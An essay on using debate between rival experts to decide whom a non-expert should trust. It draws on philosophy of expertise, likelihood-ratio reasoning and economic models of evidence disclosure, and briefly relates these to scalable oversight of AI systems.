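# Debate between rivals as a test of which expert to trust

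## The problem of judging someone who knows more than you

Debate between rivals is a way to decide whether to trust an expert whose reasoning one cannot check. In a debate, two parties defend opposed answers to a question and reply to each other before a judge, who may be a person or an AI model. The judge holds off believing the expert until someone of comparable ability has attacked the claim and the expert has replied. Trial lawyers have long used something similar, and AI researchers have more recently tried it on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The alternative is plain deference, which means adopting another's belief because they hold it, without being able to check their reasons.

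Suppose a trustee of a small pension fund hires an adviser with a doctorate in mathematics and twenty years in the markets. He recommends putting a third of the fund into a hedging scheme and explains why. She follows each step, he answers all her questions, and she can find nothing wrong with the argument. But she knows that she would probably find nothing wrong with a bad argument either, because the important steps rest on a model of interest rates that she could not rebuild or test. The adviser is her epistemic superior on this question, meaning that his knowledge, ability or both make him more likely than she is to be right. That is a good reason to believe him, but it would also make a mistake or a lie very hard for her to spot.

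In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could examine another man's claim to knowledge and tell whether it is genuine. Critias has defined temperance as knowing what one knows and does not know. Socrates objects that a man with only this general knowledge could not tell a real doctor from a pretender. To test a doctor, he argues, one must ask whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right, and only another doctor knows enough medicine to do that. Socrates goes on to imagine a people with a general skill at detecting pretenders, whom no false doctor, pilot or general could fool, but he has already said that no such science is to be found anywhere. He grants, though, that craftsmen can usually recognise a fellow craftsman, so another adviser of the same standing might be able to test the trustee's adviser even though she cannot.

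*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it is rational for laypeople to defer to experts. People hold most of their beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without possessing the evidence for them. In Hardwig's view, a layperson can still have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason for a belief, even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, and would not understand the evidence if someone explained it. Experts rely on each other in the same way. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He argues that a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred.

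Hardwig allows the layperson to raise objections, but only someone with the expert's competence can say whether an objection is any good, so the expert always has the last word when the two talk. Biased or dishonest experts "will be found out" among their peers, he writes, because their colleagues can test their arguments and need not simply accept them. He grants that when experts disagree and no ranking of them settles the matter, the layperson has no method for deciding whom to believe, and must either suspend belief or pick a side on some admittedly nonrational basis.

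In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as "at least partially blind", and then simply as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic, because if the trust is blind, it seems that the layperson cannot be rationally justified in it at all. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of another kind for thinking that one expert has a better case than another. In what Goldman called the novice/two-expert problem, two putative experts contradict each other, and the novice either has no opinion in the field or does not trust her own opinion enough to use it in choosing between them.

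His comparison is with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see it, but she can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. For experts whose claims rest on reasoning, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do similar work:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from further experts
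- appraisals by people qualified to rate them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record

The debate test relies mainly on the first of these, which is also the hardest to use. Much of what experts say in defence of a claim is what he calls esoteric. It belongs to the field, so the novice lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is true, and she usually cannot tell how strongly it supports the conclusion either. He thought she might still learn something from which expert keeps rebutting the other's points without being rebutted in turn.

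Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on the long-term prospects of AI, stands at the opposite pole from all this caution. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns machines that would greatly outperform people in virtually every field of thought. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises the rule he proposed for dealing with one: its beliefs are likelier to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. The inference looks sound as far as it goes. But anyone who wants to act on it has to know that the machine really is superior on the question at hand, and that what it tells people is what it believes. The trustee could grant everything about her adviser's brilliance and still wonder whether he earns a commission on the hedge. (How far to defer even to a proven and honest superior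 is a further dispute among philosophers.)

People who supervise AI systems are in the trustee's position whenever a system produces a long proof or a large piece of software that they could not have written and cannot fully check. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods by which supervisors judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, and debate is one proposed method.

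### Why an unopposed argument is weak evidence

A trustee who spends an afternoon failing to find a flaw may not have learned much. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias blog post "Modesty in a Disagreeable World" gave a simple reason. A man might be so clever that he can persuade a listener that any claim is true, and then persuade her that it is false. After a while she ought to notice that he has an excellent case for whichever side he takes. From then on she should stop being persuaded by his case, even though she cannot say what the equally excellent case for the other side would be.

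The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the number of times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

Suppose the adviser sounds convincing 95% of the time when he is right and 90% of the time when he is wrong. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. To revise her belief after hearing a convincing argument from him, the trustee writes it as odds and multiplies by this ratio. If she began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, her odds are now about 1.06 to 1, so her belief should rise only to about 51%.

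She would learn more if the adviser failed to convince her. He sounds unconvincing half as often when he is right (5% of the time) as when he is wrong (10%), so an unconvincing performance should lower her confidence that he is right from 50% to 33%. A convincing performance should raise it only slightly but is much more common, so the two changes, weighted by how often each happens, cancel out exactly. The same commenter made the general point that if you know some information is going to bring you to a belief, you should hold that belief already. A listener who can predict that she will leave the meeting more convinced, whatever the truth, should therefore let it change her mind only a little.

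The trustee can see that the adviser is persuasive, and she can fairly assume he would be persuasive if he were right. But she has no idea how persuasive he would be if he were wrong, and listening to him for longer will not help her find out.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, learned more or less by accident how easily false arguments could convince him, as he recounts in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had fallen for the book. The rebuttals to the rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted it, and this went on for several more rounds. He got out by reading other fringe authors, not by finding a better argument. Some were nearly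 as gifted as Velikovsky, and their theories excluded one another. Noah's flood, for example, cannot be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these books had to be wrong, yet all of them had convinced him. In effect, he had found that in ancient history falsehoods convinced him about as often as truths did, so being convinced told him almost nothing about whether a claim was true (a likelihood ratio of about 1). He decided to ignore arguments in that field and believe the professors of archaeology.

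Alexander's story is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn from hearing both sides, since he heard both sides repeatedly and was persuaded each time by whoever had written last. A different reader in the Overcoming Bias thread was more hopeful about the same back-and-forth. This reader argued that a listener can expect the first speaker's case to contain flaws she doesn't notice, and that the opponent will point out some of them, along with raising some irrelevant or mistaken objections. Going back to the first speaker then exposes faults in the objections. Whether a listener makes progress this way seems to depend on whether she can tell when a speaker has answered an objection and when he has replied without addressing it. Some listeners can do this on some subjects, but Alexander could not do it on Bronze Age chronology.

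### The debate test

The rule that follows from all this has several sources and no obvious single author. Plato supplies the thought that a fellow craftsman can recognise a fraud, and Hardwig the thought that peers find each other out. Goldman contributes the idea that a novice may learn from how experts argue even when she cannot check what they argue. Put together, they give a judge five steps:

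1. Withhold deference from the expert, however good the argument sounds.
2. Find a rival of comparable ability who disputes the claim.
3. Let the two answer each other on equal terms.
4. Judge how each of them meets the other's objections.
5. Revise trust in the claim according to how well debates of this kind sort right answers from wrong ones.

In the first step, which does not require disbelief, the trustee keeps roughly the opinion she had before the meeting and postpones the decision.

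Comparable ability matters in the second step because the trustee learns little from a mismatch. If the adviser argues against her brother-in-law, the adviser will win perhaps 98% of the time when he is right and 95% of the time when he is wrong, so she learns even less from his victory than she did from his solo performance. She therefore hires someone with the same training from a rival firm to argue against the scheme. This second specialist asks what happens to the hedge if interest rates move in a way they have not moved in the past ten years, the only period the adviser used to fit his model. The trustee would never have thought of that question, but she may well be able to see whether the adviser produces results for an earlier period, concedes the point, or starts talking about his firm's reputation. The specialists also need to argue on equal terms, with the same figures and the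 same chance to reply, because otherwise she might only learn who had more time.

People are most likely to skip the fifth step, which is to estimate how strongly a win supports the winner's claim. That strength is the win's likelihood ratio, and one has to learn it from debates whose right answers later came out. Suppose the side with the right answer wins three in four such debates. A win then has a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3, and the trustee should go from 50% to 75%. If the right side wins only 55% of the time, she should go only to 55%, which is barely worth the second specialist's fee. Her starting point also matters, since a win with a ratio of 3 raises a claim she thought 10% likely to only 25%. For a judge as easily persuaded as Alexander was, the ratio could be 1, and then no number of debates would justify a change of mind.

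### Second opinions, votes and "multi-agent debate"

Asking for a second opinion is often sensible, but unlike a debate, it doesn't make the experts answer each other's objections in front of the judge. A patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is now relying on those doctors. Hardwig observed that such checking only lengthens the chain of reliance: the patient has reason to believe that one doctor has reason to believe that another has reason to believe the diagnosis. If the second doctor disagrees with the first, the patient has to choose between two verdicts, which is the novice/two-expert problem.

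Counting experts has a related weakness. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, simply because he believes it. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, but a novice who sees only the totals may not realise that they are copying him. Votes can also go wrong even when every voter is independent and sensible. An example that another Overcoming Bias commenter credited to a talk by Christian List can be put in medical terms. Three doctors consider whether a patient has a certain infection, whether a drug will work if he has it, and whether the drug will work. The first says that he has the infection and the drug will not work. The second agrees that the drug will not work, but says it would if he had the infection. The third says that he has the infection and the drug will work. Each doctor is consistent, but two of the three hold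 that he has the infection, two that the drug will work if he has it, and two that the drug will not work. A patient who follows the majority on every question therefore contradicts himself. A judge who hears the doctors argue can at least ask which of the three majority conclusions to reject.

AI researchers also use the phrase "multi-agent debate" for a procedure that is closer to a vote. Several language models, often copies of the same one, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer becomes the result. No model has to defend the unpopular answer to the end, and no separate judge watches how well the objections hold up. If the models are copies that share a blind spot, their agreement, like that of the guru's followers, is little evidence that they are right.

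## What winning a debate shows about the winner

The trustee will still not understand most of what she hears when a rival specialist debates her adviser. Goldman argued that she can learn something from the debate anyway. Later philosophers have built on his argument or attacked it, and one needs to know its steps to judge the attacks.

### From performance to expertise to truth

Some statements in an expert's case are exoteric, which in Goldman's usage means that the novice can find out for herself, now or later, whether they are true. The adviser's report gives the dates of the interest rates he used, so the trustee can check that they cover only ten years. But many of his statements are esoteric. She won't understand some of these because of the vocabulary, and she won't be able to assess others even though she understands them, such as a claim that rates jump by three points in a month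 less than once a century.

A listener has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification for believing an expert's conclusion if she can establish the premises and see that they strongly support it. She can rarely do this when two experts disagree, because the second expert will usually deny a premise, or deny that the premises support the conclusion, and she cannot tell who is right about that either. For indirect argumentative justification, she only has to infer from how the two experts argue which of them knows more.

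Goldman's example is a lopsided exchange. Whenever the second expert offers evidence, the first has an apparent rebuttal. When the first offers evidence, the second never manages one. The novice cannot say whether the rebuttals are any good, or how strongly the unrebutted evidence supports the first expert's view. Even so, the first expert seems to be doing better, and Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He then makes two inferences:

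1. The best explanation of the first expert's performance is that she has more information on the question, or a better method for using it, or both.
2. Someone with more expertise is more likely to hold the true view, so her conclusion is probably the correct one.

This was his answer to Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust is blind.

"Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" by Alvin Goldman treats dialectical superiority, or outperforming a rival in debate, as only a "non-conclusive" indicator of expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign still. A quick reply may mean that the expert met the objection years ago and thought it through, but a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can be just as quick.

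An inference to the best explanation is only as strong as that explanation's advantage over the alternatives. The winner of a debate may know more, but she may also have had a better coach, met an opponent on a bad day, or had the easier side to defend because it was true. The debate test calls for a rival of comparable ability, and between well-matched rivals a win is evidence about the claim more than about the person. If the trustee already knows that her adviser and the rival are about equally good, she can't learn much from a one-sided debate about which is the better mathematician. She may still learn who has looked harder at this particular hedge, or who had taken a position that nobody could have defended well.

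Goldman's own definitions reveal a gap in the second inference. An expert in his strong sense holds many true beliefs about the main questions of a field and has the skill to answer new ones. An expert in a weaker sense need only know the evidence and what prominent people in the field have made of it, and may be largely wrong on the main questions. A debater mostly displays the weaker kind of expertise. Meeting every point shows that she knows the arguments, but the judge needs a further reason to think that people who know the arguments in this field tend to be right.

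In some fields, better-informed experts may be no more likely to be right. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases. This is hard to believe of all expertise, since astronomers predict eclipses and mechanics repair engines. But it could easily hold for, say, ten-year forecasts of interest rates. There, even a debate that reliably picked out the better-informed forecaster wouldn't show whose forecast was more likely to be right.

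An invented example illustrates how the two inferences combine. Suppose that the more knowledgeable expert wins 80% of debates and is right in 75% of disagreements. If knowledge is the only link between winning and being right, the winner is right 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). If the more knowledgeable expert is right only 55% of the time, the winner is right 53% of the time, and the debate is little help in deciding whom to trust.

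### How far a win should move belief

If a judge knew how often the expert wins when right and how often when wrong, she could skip both inferences and multiply her odds that the expert is right by the likelihood ratio of the result. The table shows this calculation for three debates. The first two columns of figures describe the debate, and the rest give the judge's belief that the expert is right.

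| Debate | Expert wins when right | Expert wins when wrong | Belief before | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match, no prior view | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Star debater, no prior view | 90% | 70% | 50% | 56% | 25% |
| Even match, trusted expert | 70% | 30% | 80% | 90% | 63% |

The star debater wins 90% of his debates when he is right and 70% when he is wrong. Because he usually wins either way, a win should raise the judge's confidence that he is right only from 50% to 56%. A loss should lower it to 25%, since he loses three times as often when he is wrong as when he is right. If he is right half the time, the right side wins 60% of his debates, which is the average of 90% when he is on that side and 30% when his opponent is. A judge who knew only that average would go to 60% after a win and 40% after a loss, so she would trust him slightly too much after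 a win and far too much after a loss.

Losing a debate need not end trust in an adviser. Suppose the trustee had good reason to put her adviser's chance of being right at 80%, perhaps because earlier advice of the same kind had worked out. After he loses an even debate, she should still put it at 63%. A second loss, to a new rival with different objections, would lower it to 42%, provided the two results are independent given the truth. If the second rival only repeats what the first one said, she learns little from the second loss.

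A novice can see who won a debate but doesn't know how often mistaken experts win, which experiments with lay judges have tried to measure. Most philosophical critics of Goldman argue, in effect, that mistaken experts win more often than he thought, or that a novice can't know how often they do.

### Demeanour for sale

Brewer opens *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* with a thought experiment in which two groups of expert mathematicians still disagree about whether Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem works after hearing each other's reasons. He mockingly suggests bringing in a dozen or so people who are not mathematicians to hear from both sides. This sounds ridiculous, but it is more or less what happens when rival scientific experts testify before a jury.

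*Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists Brewer's four ways a layperson might come to defer to an expert with good reason. She might understand the technical argument itself, which is rare. She might test the argument against general rules of reasoning, judge the expert's demeanour (how sincere, confident and unbiased he seems), or compare credentials. Brewer trusts credentials most, but admits that ranking them takes further experts and that rival experts often have similar ones.

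Goldman reports the point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where it fetches a high price, as it did in the days of the sophists and does now in adversarial legal systems. Lawyers will pay for a witness who seems convincing whether or not the testimony is true. The more such witnesses they hire and train, the more often a mistaken expert seems convincing. This brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, which makes demeanour weaker evidence of who is right.

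Goldman can fairly answer that he never meant dialectical superiority to be about demeanour. Brewer's own second route is a better match for it. A layperson can notice that an expert has contradicted himself, or that he cannot consistently maintain a basic distinction, such as the one between causing something and failing to prevent it, and neither fault can be corrected by good clothes or a confident voice.

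Guerrero makes a stronger version of this objection in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*. He considers cases where the expert knows far more than the listener, both of them realise it, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for distrust. Such cases are common in ordinary life and include patients with their doctors, clients with their lawyers and voters with their politicians. He argues that a good coach would train the expert to respond confidently to every objection, even when the expert had no real response. Guerrero sees virtually no limit to how well this could work, since the listener isn't following the technical content.

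Coaching directly weakens Goldman's example. The novice was supposed to notice that one expert's points went unrebutted, without judging whether any rebuttal succeeded. But a coached expert always has something to say that sounds like a rebuttal. Counting replies would therefore rate both experts equally, and the novice would have to judge esoteric claims to count only the good ones.

Guerrero also separates questions that people can confuse when judging a debate. Whether someone is an expert, and whether she is more expert than her opponent, are different questions from whether she is saying the truest thing she can and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. Goldman's first inference is about comparative expertise, and even a brilliant debater may be insincere.

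The best reply to this depends largely on the opponent. A confident non-answer may satisfy a listener who has nobody to help her, but in a debate the rival speaks next. He can say plainly that he asked how much the hedge would have lost in the years before the adviser's data begin, and that the adviser has not given a figure. If the adviser evades the question again, the trustee needs no mathematics to notice that it has now come up three times. Guerrero himself counts this among the signs that an expert lacks integrity. He calls it "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to the refutation. The reply works only when the rival can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check, and some disputes can't be reduced that far. The rival must also be as well prepared as the adviser. If only one of them has had a coach, the trustee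 is in the situation described in the second row of the table.

### Whether a novice can use the evidence at all

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues against the whole project of giving novices criteria for choosing between experts. On debate he largely sides with Guerrero. He says that convincing rebuttals show familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, and that a well-prepared debater should outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He thinks disputes such as the one over climate change very likely persist partly because both sides appear to have good arguments and replies.

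Levy's general argument borrows the idea of epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field settles a question in another by assessing the evidence himself. A virologist, for example, may be a poor judge of whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Philosophers who write on the subject treat such verdicts as unreliable. Levy points out that a novice who decides which expert's rebuttal succeeded is doing the same thing with even less training, so her verdict deserves even less confidence. Judging the experts' polish tells her little about their expertise, and she lacks the expertise to judge the substance.

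Levy thinks laypeople use Goldman's criteria sensibly to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities and journals will come to trust the people and findings those institutions endorse, while someone who starts with bad sources will apply the same criteria just as conscientiously and end up trusting more bad sources. Neither can use the criteria to show that their starting point was right.

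This objection is powerful against a viewer who watches two people argue about the climate on television and goes with her impression. It seems to me much weaker against a judge in the trustee's position. Levy himself concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one from scratch, since the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. If both specialists accept that the model rests on ten years of data and that interest rates behaved differently before then, the trustee can take those points as settled and focus on what they still dispute, which may be a narrow question about one missing test.

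His examples are also unrepresentative, because they are long-running public controversies in which each side has had years to prepare its replies. Levy remarks that if track records were easy to read in some dispute, people would already have used them and the dispute would not have lasted. Similarly, disputes that a good exchange of arguments can settle tend to get settled and forgotten, so the ones still running are those it failed to settle. They are a poor guide to how well debate would work on a new question such as the pension fund's hedge.

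A measured success rate would answer Levy more fully. Suppose that judges like the trustee, hearing debates like this one, had picked the right side 70% of the time on questions whose answers later became clear to everyone. She could then reasonably become 70% confident in her own pick, even if she couldn't explain why any single rebuttal worked. She would still be extending her trust from the old questions to the new one, as Levy might point out, but she would be relying on results that a novice can check, and people have no better grounds for trusting a thermometer. She should worry more about whether the old questions resemble the new one. Questions that get clear answers may be easier, or arouse less passion, than the ones people most want debated, and then the 70% may not carry over. Without such a record, Levy's pessimism looks about right to me.

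### When other evidence should outweigh a debate

Goldman's other four sources of evidence should sometimes outweigh a debate result. A useful comparison is a win in the table's even debate, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3.

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence. They help because a statement can be esoteric at one time, so that only experts can judge it, and exoteric later, when novices can check it too. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such statements must have some way of knowing that the novice lacks. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are very many possible answers, as there were for the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft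 on the moon.

A good track record can easily outweigh the result of a debate. Suppose one expert has been right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of this kind and the other on 60%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the first is right about 86% of the time (odds of 6 to 1). If he then loses a debate between evenly matched debaters, which the correct side wins 70% of the time, the judge should still give him a 72% chance of being right.

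Such records are scarce, though. A juror cannot look up how an expert witness's past opinions turned out. Levy notes that even a mechanic's record covers less than it seems to. If the new brake pads work, that is evidence that he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. On large social questions, experts may still disagree years later about what happened. Levy's example is the 2008 recession, which some researchers link to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while others find that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. A record on the same sort of question should outweigh one debate, but a record on related questions may not.

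Agreement among other experts can also outweigh a debate, if enough of them are sufficiently independent. Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time and errs independently of the others. Each opinion then has a ratio of 1.5, so a majority that leads by two has a ratio of 2.25, about the same as the debate, and a lead of three gives about 3.4. If the experts all take their view from one leader, the ratio stays at 1.5 however many there are.

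According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who agrees 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true adds nothing, even though he sometimes dissents. Goldman describes two ways to meet this condition. The second expert may have separate evidence, such as her own experiment, or she may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections he had not considered, and find that the objections fail. The second way is close to a private debate. A consensus among scientists who regularly criticise each other may therefore already reflect the results of many debates. If so, a poor performance by its spokesman in one public debate should hardly change anyone's mind.

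Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, thinks Goldman was too critical of going by the numbers. He grants that it is often a bad idea but rejects what he calls the non-independence principle, on which Goldman's criticism relies. Coady argues that the principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. The principle might fail, for example, if a thousand doctors each decided to follow a certain cardiologist after seeing how well his patients did. The size of his following would then be evidence about him, even though none of the doctors had examined his latest claim. Coady still finds an important truth behind the principle, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades, where people copy those who chose before them instead of using their own information. He ends with a qualified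 defence of going by the numbers.

In practice the two may differ little. Goldman allows that a novice might be right to follow the numbers when all or almost all of the other experts take one side, and objects mainly to letting a modest majority decide. Parliament of Australia's *When experts conflict* likewise finds the method most justified when the numbers substantially favour one side. Levy objects that a layperson cannot tell healthy reliance among scientists from groupthink, because all scientists depend heavily on each other's work. That objection has some force against a consensus of any size, but an overwhelming majority can be discounted more and still count as evidence. If only one opinion in ten counted as independent, a lead of ninety would still be worth a lead of nine, far more than a single debate, while a split of 55 to 45 would be worth almost nothing.

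Credentials are most useful before the debate begins, when the trustee is deciding whom to invite. If a licensed engineer loses to a charming amateur, the engineer's credentials should usually outweigh the amateur's victory. But credentials cannot settle a choice between two people with similar doctorates, and in lasting disputes both sides tend to have impressive credentials. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences, among the allies of campaigners who set out to sow doubt about established science. Guerrero adds that some industries have created institutions and "peer-reviewed" journals to bolster the credentials of experts who support their position. A judge also should not count credentials and a debate win as fully separate evidence, since both may reflect the same general ability.

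Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about an expert. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap might be because companies prefer to fund work on drugs that look promising. Even so, a reader could have guessed before opening a company's report that it would not be unfavourable, so should not be much impressed when it isn't.

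Goldman says that if just one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with nothing else to go on should favour the other. Guerrero would discount entirely the word of an expert whose sponsor is paying for a particular statement and wants people to accept it whether or not it is true. But such sponsorship is less of a reason to reject an argument that a capable rival has examined in public and failed to refute. A conflict of interest should outweigh a debate win mainly when the interested party also controls the evidence, so that the rival had nothing to test. Often a conflict of interest cannot show which expert to trust, because both have something at stake. Guerrero observes that nearly all experts do, if one counts reputation and influence as well as money.

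A layperson can sometimes change an expert's interests instead of weighing them. Guerrero recalls that officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines for the millennium computer bug were on a flight when the year 2000 began. The trustee could ask her adviser to put a third of his own savings into the hedge. If he agreed, that would be better evidence of his sincerity than any he could give in a debate, though he might still be wrong about interest rates.

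## Why a rival has reason to expose errors

The trustee can use her adviser's self-interest by asking him to stake his savings on his advice. A debate also uses the self-interest of a second specialist, who gains if the first one loses. She doesn't have to trust this rival any more than she trusts her adviser, as long as he would gain from showing her the adviser's mistakes. Economists' models of this incentive give fairly exact conditions for it to work.

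### Hiding facts and faking them

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model can withhold facts but cannot fake them. Their disclosures to the judge are verifiable, meaning that a party could not show her something if it were false, whereas he could make an unverifiable assertion whether or not it was true.

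Suppose a burst water main floods a workshop and wrecks six of its ten machines, each worth $1,000. On a scale of 0 to 10, the true damage is 6. The owner wants the judge to set the damage high, and the water company wants it set low. Both know which machines still work, and either can have any machine switched on in front of the judge. The judge is unsophisticated. She believes what she sees, never asks why a party chose to show her one machine and not another, and assumes that half the machines she hasn't seen are wrecked.

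Her estimate starts at 5. Each wreck she sees raises it by half a point, and each working machine lowers it by half a point. If she heard only from the owner, he would show her the six wrecks and her estimate would be 8 (the six plus half of the other four). If she heard only from the company, it would show her the four working machines and her estimate would be 3.

When the owner and the company are both present, her estimate reaches 6. Suppose she has seen five wrecks and one working machine, which puts her estimate at 7. The company can bring it down to 6 by starting up two more machines. If the owner then shows his last wreck and the company its last working machine, she has seen every machine and her estimate is again 6. Whenever her estimate is above 6, there is a working machine she hasn't seen, and whenever it is below 6, there is an unseen wreck. So whenever her estimate is wrong,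 one of the parties can gain by showing her another machine. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can, in this way, reduce or even eliminate the judge's need to be sophisticated or to know much beforehand.

A sophisticated judge might not need the company. If she knows that the owner wants a high figure and could show her every wreck, she can assume that any machine he leaves out is working and get to 6 from his evidence alone. But this only works if she knows what he was able to show. If two of the wrecks are stuck in a flooded basement and she doesn't know, she will count them as working and arrive at 4. A trustee is usually in this position with an adviser, because she doesn't know which analyses he could have run and chose not to mention.

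Now suppose the machines were scrapped before the hearing, so the parties can only talk. The owner says the flood wrecked all ten, and the company says it wrecked none. Each cares only about the size of the award, so each would say the same thing whether the true damage was 2 machines or 9. Since the two statements are equally probable whatever the truth is, their likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's estimate stays at 5. Longer speeches wouldn't help her, because the owner could give any speech that helps him when the damage is 9 just as easily when it is 2. In a laboratory test reported in *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), competition between experts did not by itself bring unsophisticated subjects up to the level of sophisticated ones, but adding a penalty for lying did.

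Most evidence lies between a running machine and a bare assertion. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, gives the example of a house deed. If forgery is possible, the deed proves only that the person has owned a home or that somebody has committed forgery. That still rules something out. Similarly, if the owner can always produce a photograph of a real wreck and can fake one for a fifth of the working machines, a photograph has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the machine being a wreck. The ratio falls towards 1 as faking gets easier.

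Whether a fact is verifiable also depends on who is judging. If the adviser and his rival interpret a table of past bond yields in opposite ways, and the trustee cannot follow either interpretation, she is left with two contradictory claims that she cannot check.

### How much the parties have to prove

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that the parties need to prove surprisingly little when the judge knows they want different conclusions, even if she knows very little else about their preferences or strategies.

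Lipman explains the result with a slightly modified version of their model, in which the damage is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The claimant has no evidence. The defendant cannot prove the true figure, but for each false figure he has a document that rules out only that figure. The judge has time for two messages. Although only the defendant has documents, taking both messages from him can rule out only two figures and may leave her with 998 possibilities.

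The judge does far better to let the claimant name a figure for the damage and then let the defendant reply. If the defendant cannot refute the figure, she accepts it. If he can, she awards the claimant the lowest amount possible. The claimant then does best to name the true figure, because the defendant has a document that refutes every other one. The judge therefore learns the exact damage from one unsupported claim and one chance to refute it. She could not be sure of learning as much from 500 of the defendant's documents.

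Lipman and Seppi generalise this into a rule they call "believe unless refuted". The judge accepts a claim until someone refutes it and proposes another, and she ends up believing the last claim that no one has refuted. For this to lead her to the truth, the speakers must know the truth, each must get at least one turn, and for any two conclusions she might reach, one speaker must prefer the first and another the second. A speaker who wants her to believe the truth instead of a false claim must also have evidence that supports the truth and contradicts that claim.

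The proof starts by supposing that the listener is about to end up believing a false claim. Some speaker would prefer her to believe the truth, and he gets a turn to speak. He can refute the false claim and state the true one, which nobody can then refute. So she could not have ended up believing the false claim. Proposals for debate between AI models rely on much the same asymmetry between true and false claims.

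Even an honest and well-informed opponent cannot refute some false claims. A firm can show the profits it has earned, but it cannot prove that it has no others hidden away. Lipman and Seppi deal with this with a burden of proof. Anyone who says the profits were higher has to produce evidence of the higher figure, while a claim that they were lower stands until someone shows more. The trustee could apply the same rule. If the adviser says rates have never jumped by three points in a month, his rival needs only one counterexample. If the rival says the adviser takes a secret commission, the rival should have to show it, because the adviser cannot document its absence.

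A rival can deter false claims largely because a refuted claim is punished harshly. In the workshop example, suppose the owner gives the judge a list of wrecked machines and the company tries to find one on the list that runs. An owner with six wrecks is tempted to list seven. If the judge merely strikes off the false entry when the company finds it, he loses nothing by trying. If she instead awards him nothing, he gains 1 when he gets away with it and loses 6 when he doesn't, so listing the seventh machine is worthwhile only if the company would miss it more than six times in seven. Even a fairly careless opponent can therefore keep him honest. However, an owner who made an innocent mistake would also lose everything. This never happens in the model, because the speakers know the truth, but real advisers are often sincerely wrong. To be fair to them, a judge has to soften the penalty, and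 the rival must then catch false claims more often to deter lying.

### When the judge has time for only two arguments

A judge can seldom examine all the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how she should run a debate if she can hear only two arguments. One of their examples is a public debate about whether education has recently improved in most of the world's capitals. This example fits their model if only five cities count: Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. The level of education in each city has either risen or fallen, which gives 32 possible combinations. Both debaters know all five results, but each can cite only true results that favour their own side. The judge wants to decide for the side that has at least three cities, and she announces in advance which arguments will win.

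| Format | What the first speaker needs to win | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker gives two arguments | Any two favourable cities | 10 |
| One speaker gives two arguments | Both Asian cities, or two of the other three | 4 |
| Both speak at once, one argument each | Best rule available | 5 |
| One speaks, the other replies | Best rule available | 3 |
| One speaks, the other replies | No reply from the same group of cities | 7 |
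| One lists three cities, the other replies | No reply that refutes a listed city | 0 |

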